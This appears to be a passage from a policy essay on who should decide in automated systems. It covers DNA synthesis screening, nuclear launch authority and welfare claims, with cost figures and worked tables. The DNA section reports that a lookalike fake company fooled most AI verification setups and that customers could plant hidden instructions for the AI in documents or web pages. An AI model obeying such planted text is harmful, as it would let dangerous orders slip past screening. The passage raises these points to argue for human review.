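A rule for the whole US market would have considerable influence abroad. US customers buy roughly 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins argue that foreign suppliers would screen orders to keep those customers (*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, 2026). They think such a rule could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. It would be easier to set up than a world authority, but anyone looking for a careless supplier could still turn to the other half.

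Countries broadly agree on wanting to avoid a pandemic, but they differ in what they can afford. Zakaria and colleagues recommend starting with basic checks everywhere and strengthening them gradually, because suppliers in poorer countries may give up on rules that demand best practice immediately. This fits the second step of the procedure, in which the larger body sets a minimum.

Software has to do most of the screening because there are too many orders for people to read. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a test of more than 150,000 real sequences, over 99% of which passed automatically. Even so, many suppliers and other commenters told the US government that checking false alarms by hand was the greatest cost of screening, according to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*.

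AI can help with these checks too. In *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (2026), Acelas, Palya and colleagues had five AI models from 2025 verify 41 customers' employers, email addresses and past research. The best model's verdicts were right 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for two human experts. A check cost $1.18 with the AI, including the time of a person who made the final decision, and $14.04 without it. About 0.85% of the sequences in the larger test, or roughly 1,275, matched a controlled organism or human virus. If each came from a different customer, AI would cut the cost of checking those customers from about $17,900 to $1,500.

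However, the 41 customers were real researchers with nothing to hide. When Acelas and colleagues tried a fabricated customer whose company had nearly the same web address as a real Belgian one, eight of ten AI setups confused the two companies. Newer models may be harder to fool, but fakes may also become harder to spot. Acelas and colleagues also warn that a customer could hide instructions to the AI in documents or web pages. This evidence supports their conclusion that people should decide whether to ship a flagged order.

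Who should decide depends on whether a mistake can be undone. A supplier can ship a delayed order the next day, but it can't recall a sequence that someone has already used. So software should be free to hold orders and to release those with no match, while a person decides whether to release the ones it holds. This is roughly the opposite of the welfare case, where software can safely approve but shouldn't refuse. The answer would change if repeated tests by outsiders showed that AI checks were reliable against customers trying to deceive them.

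### Authorizing the use of nuclear weapons

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. A White House briefing archived by The American Presidency Project described this as the two countries' first such statement. National security adviser Jake Sullivan said neither country was about to hand the decision to AI. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes him as calling the principle "a good place to start".

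The statement provides for no inspections or penalties, and Biden left office two months later. In December 2024, a month after the statement, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement that people take positive action before a president's order to use nuclear weapons is carried out. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

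The first step of the procedure places this decision at the global level, since a nuclear war would harm countries that took no part in it. But no world body controls the weapons, and the governments that have them won't give them up to one, so the decision stays with national leaders. A treaty could still limit what those leaders may do, much as an international standard for DNA could limit national suppliers.

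A long-range missile can arrive in about half an hour, which leaves very little time to decide. On the grid, the lack of time was a good reason to let software act. But here a mistake could kill millions of people and nobody could undo it, so irreversibility matters more than speed.

Even an excellent warning system would mostly give false alarms if attacks were rare enough. Suppose it catches 99% of real attacks and gives only one false alarm per century, and the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. Over a thousand years it would give about ten false alarms and one true one, so an alarm would have only a 9% chance of being real. In 1983 a Soviet system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that the alarm was false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. An AI system might have reached the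 same conclusion, but nobody has a record of real nuclear attacks to test it on.

A human who makes the final decision may still have little real authority. A president with ten minutes to decide would depend heavily on what the warning system reported, much as the overloaded benefits official depended on her software. According to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024), the leaders also stressed prudence in developing military AI, but this is too vague to cover the problem. AI could help sort data from satellites and radar, but it shouldn't recommend a launch, and officers should be able to check its warnings against a separate source.

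A country whose weapons could not survive a first strike would have a stronger reason to automate retaliation, because waiting might leave it unable to retaliate. Putting some missiles on submarines would be safer than automating, because those missiles could survive an attack and a leader could wait to find out whether an alarm is real. That would remove most of the case for giving the decision to a machine.

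### The four answers

| Decision | Level | Decider | Test that settles it | Fact that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a grid | The connected grid | Automatic controls, within limits set by engineers | Speed | Enough stored energy to give operators several minutes |
| Granting or refusing a benefit | Nation, or state where few people move for benefits | Software may approve; an official decides refusals and debts | Whether people can notice and reverse errors | Audits showing that software wrongly refuses fewer people, with payments continuing during appeals |
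| Shipping synthetic DNA | World for minimum standards, nation for enforcement | Software clears orders with no match; a person decides the rest | Spillovers for the level, reversibility for the decider | AI checks that reliably catch customers who lie |
| Using nuclear weapons | Nation, because no world body controls the weapons | The national leader | Reversibility | No weapons that could survive a first strike |

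### When the tests conflict

The tests give fairly consistent answers about the grid, but at least two of them conflict in each of the other cases. For DNA, the spillover and accountability tests conflict. Someone who split an order among ten suppliers would be easiest to catch if one screener saw all the orders in the world. But if that screener wrongly blocked an order from a researcher in Kenya, she would have almost no influence over it. She could complain to her government, which would be one of nearly two hundred. A national screener would be easier to correct but also easier to evade.

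Converting everything into a common unit, such as money or lives, and adding it up works when people agree on the exchange rates, as they roughly do when an engineer compares the cost of a battery with the cost of a blackout. But people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about how much extra risk of a pandemic is worth accepting so that researchers can hold their screener to account, and there is no formula for deciding who is right.

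A welfare example shows how this can change who decides. Suppose an office receives 1,000 urgent claims, of which 900 are valid. Software could decide them all immediately, but it would wrongly refuse 18 people, who would each go eight weeks without money until they won an appeal. Alternatively, the software could pay the clear claims immediately and send 200 doubtful ones to officials, who would take a week. Of those 200, 150 are valid. The officials would wrongly refuse three people, who would wait nine weeks in all. The other 147 would wait one week, though the software would have paid most of them immediately. Both arrangements would pay the same number of invalid claims.

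One reasonable approach is to count every week without money equally. Another is to give later weeks more weight, because people use up their savings and then miss the rent. In the last column of the table, the second week counts twice as much as the first, the third counts three times as much, and so on.

| Arrangement | Weeks without money, counted equally | Weeks without money, later weeks weighted more |
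|---|---|---|
| Software decides every claim | 144 | 648 |
| Officials decide the doubtful claims | 174 | 282 |

Counting every week equally favors the software, while giving later weeks more weight favors the officials by more than two to one. Someone who thinks people are owed a human decision before they lose an income has another reason, not included in either column, to choose the officials.

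The office may be able to avoid the dispute by getting faster answers from its officials. If they take *x* weeks, the unweighted total for their arrangement is 150*x* + 24, which is below the software's 144 when *x* is less than 0.8. Officials who answered within five days would do better on both counts, so hiring a few more might be easier than getting everyone to agree on how to weigh hardship.
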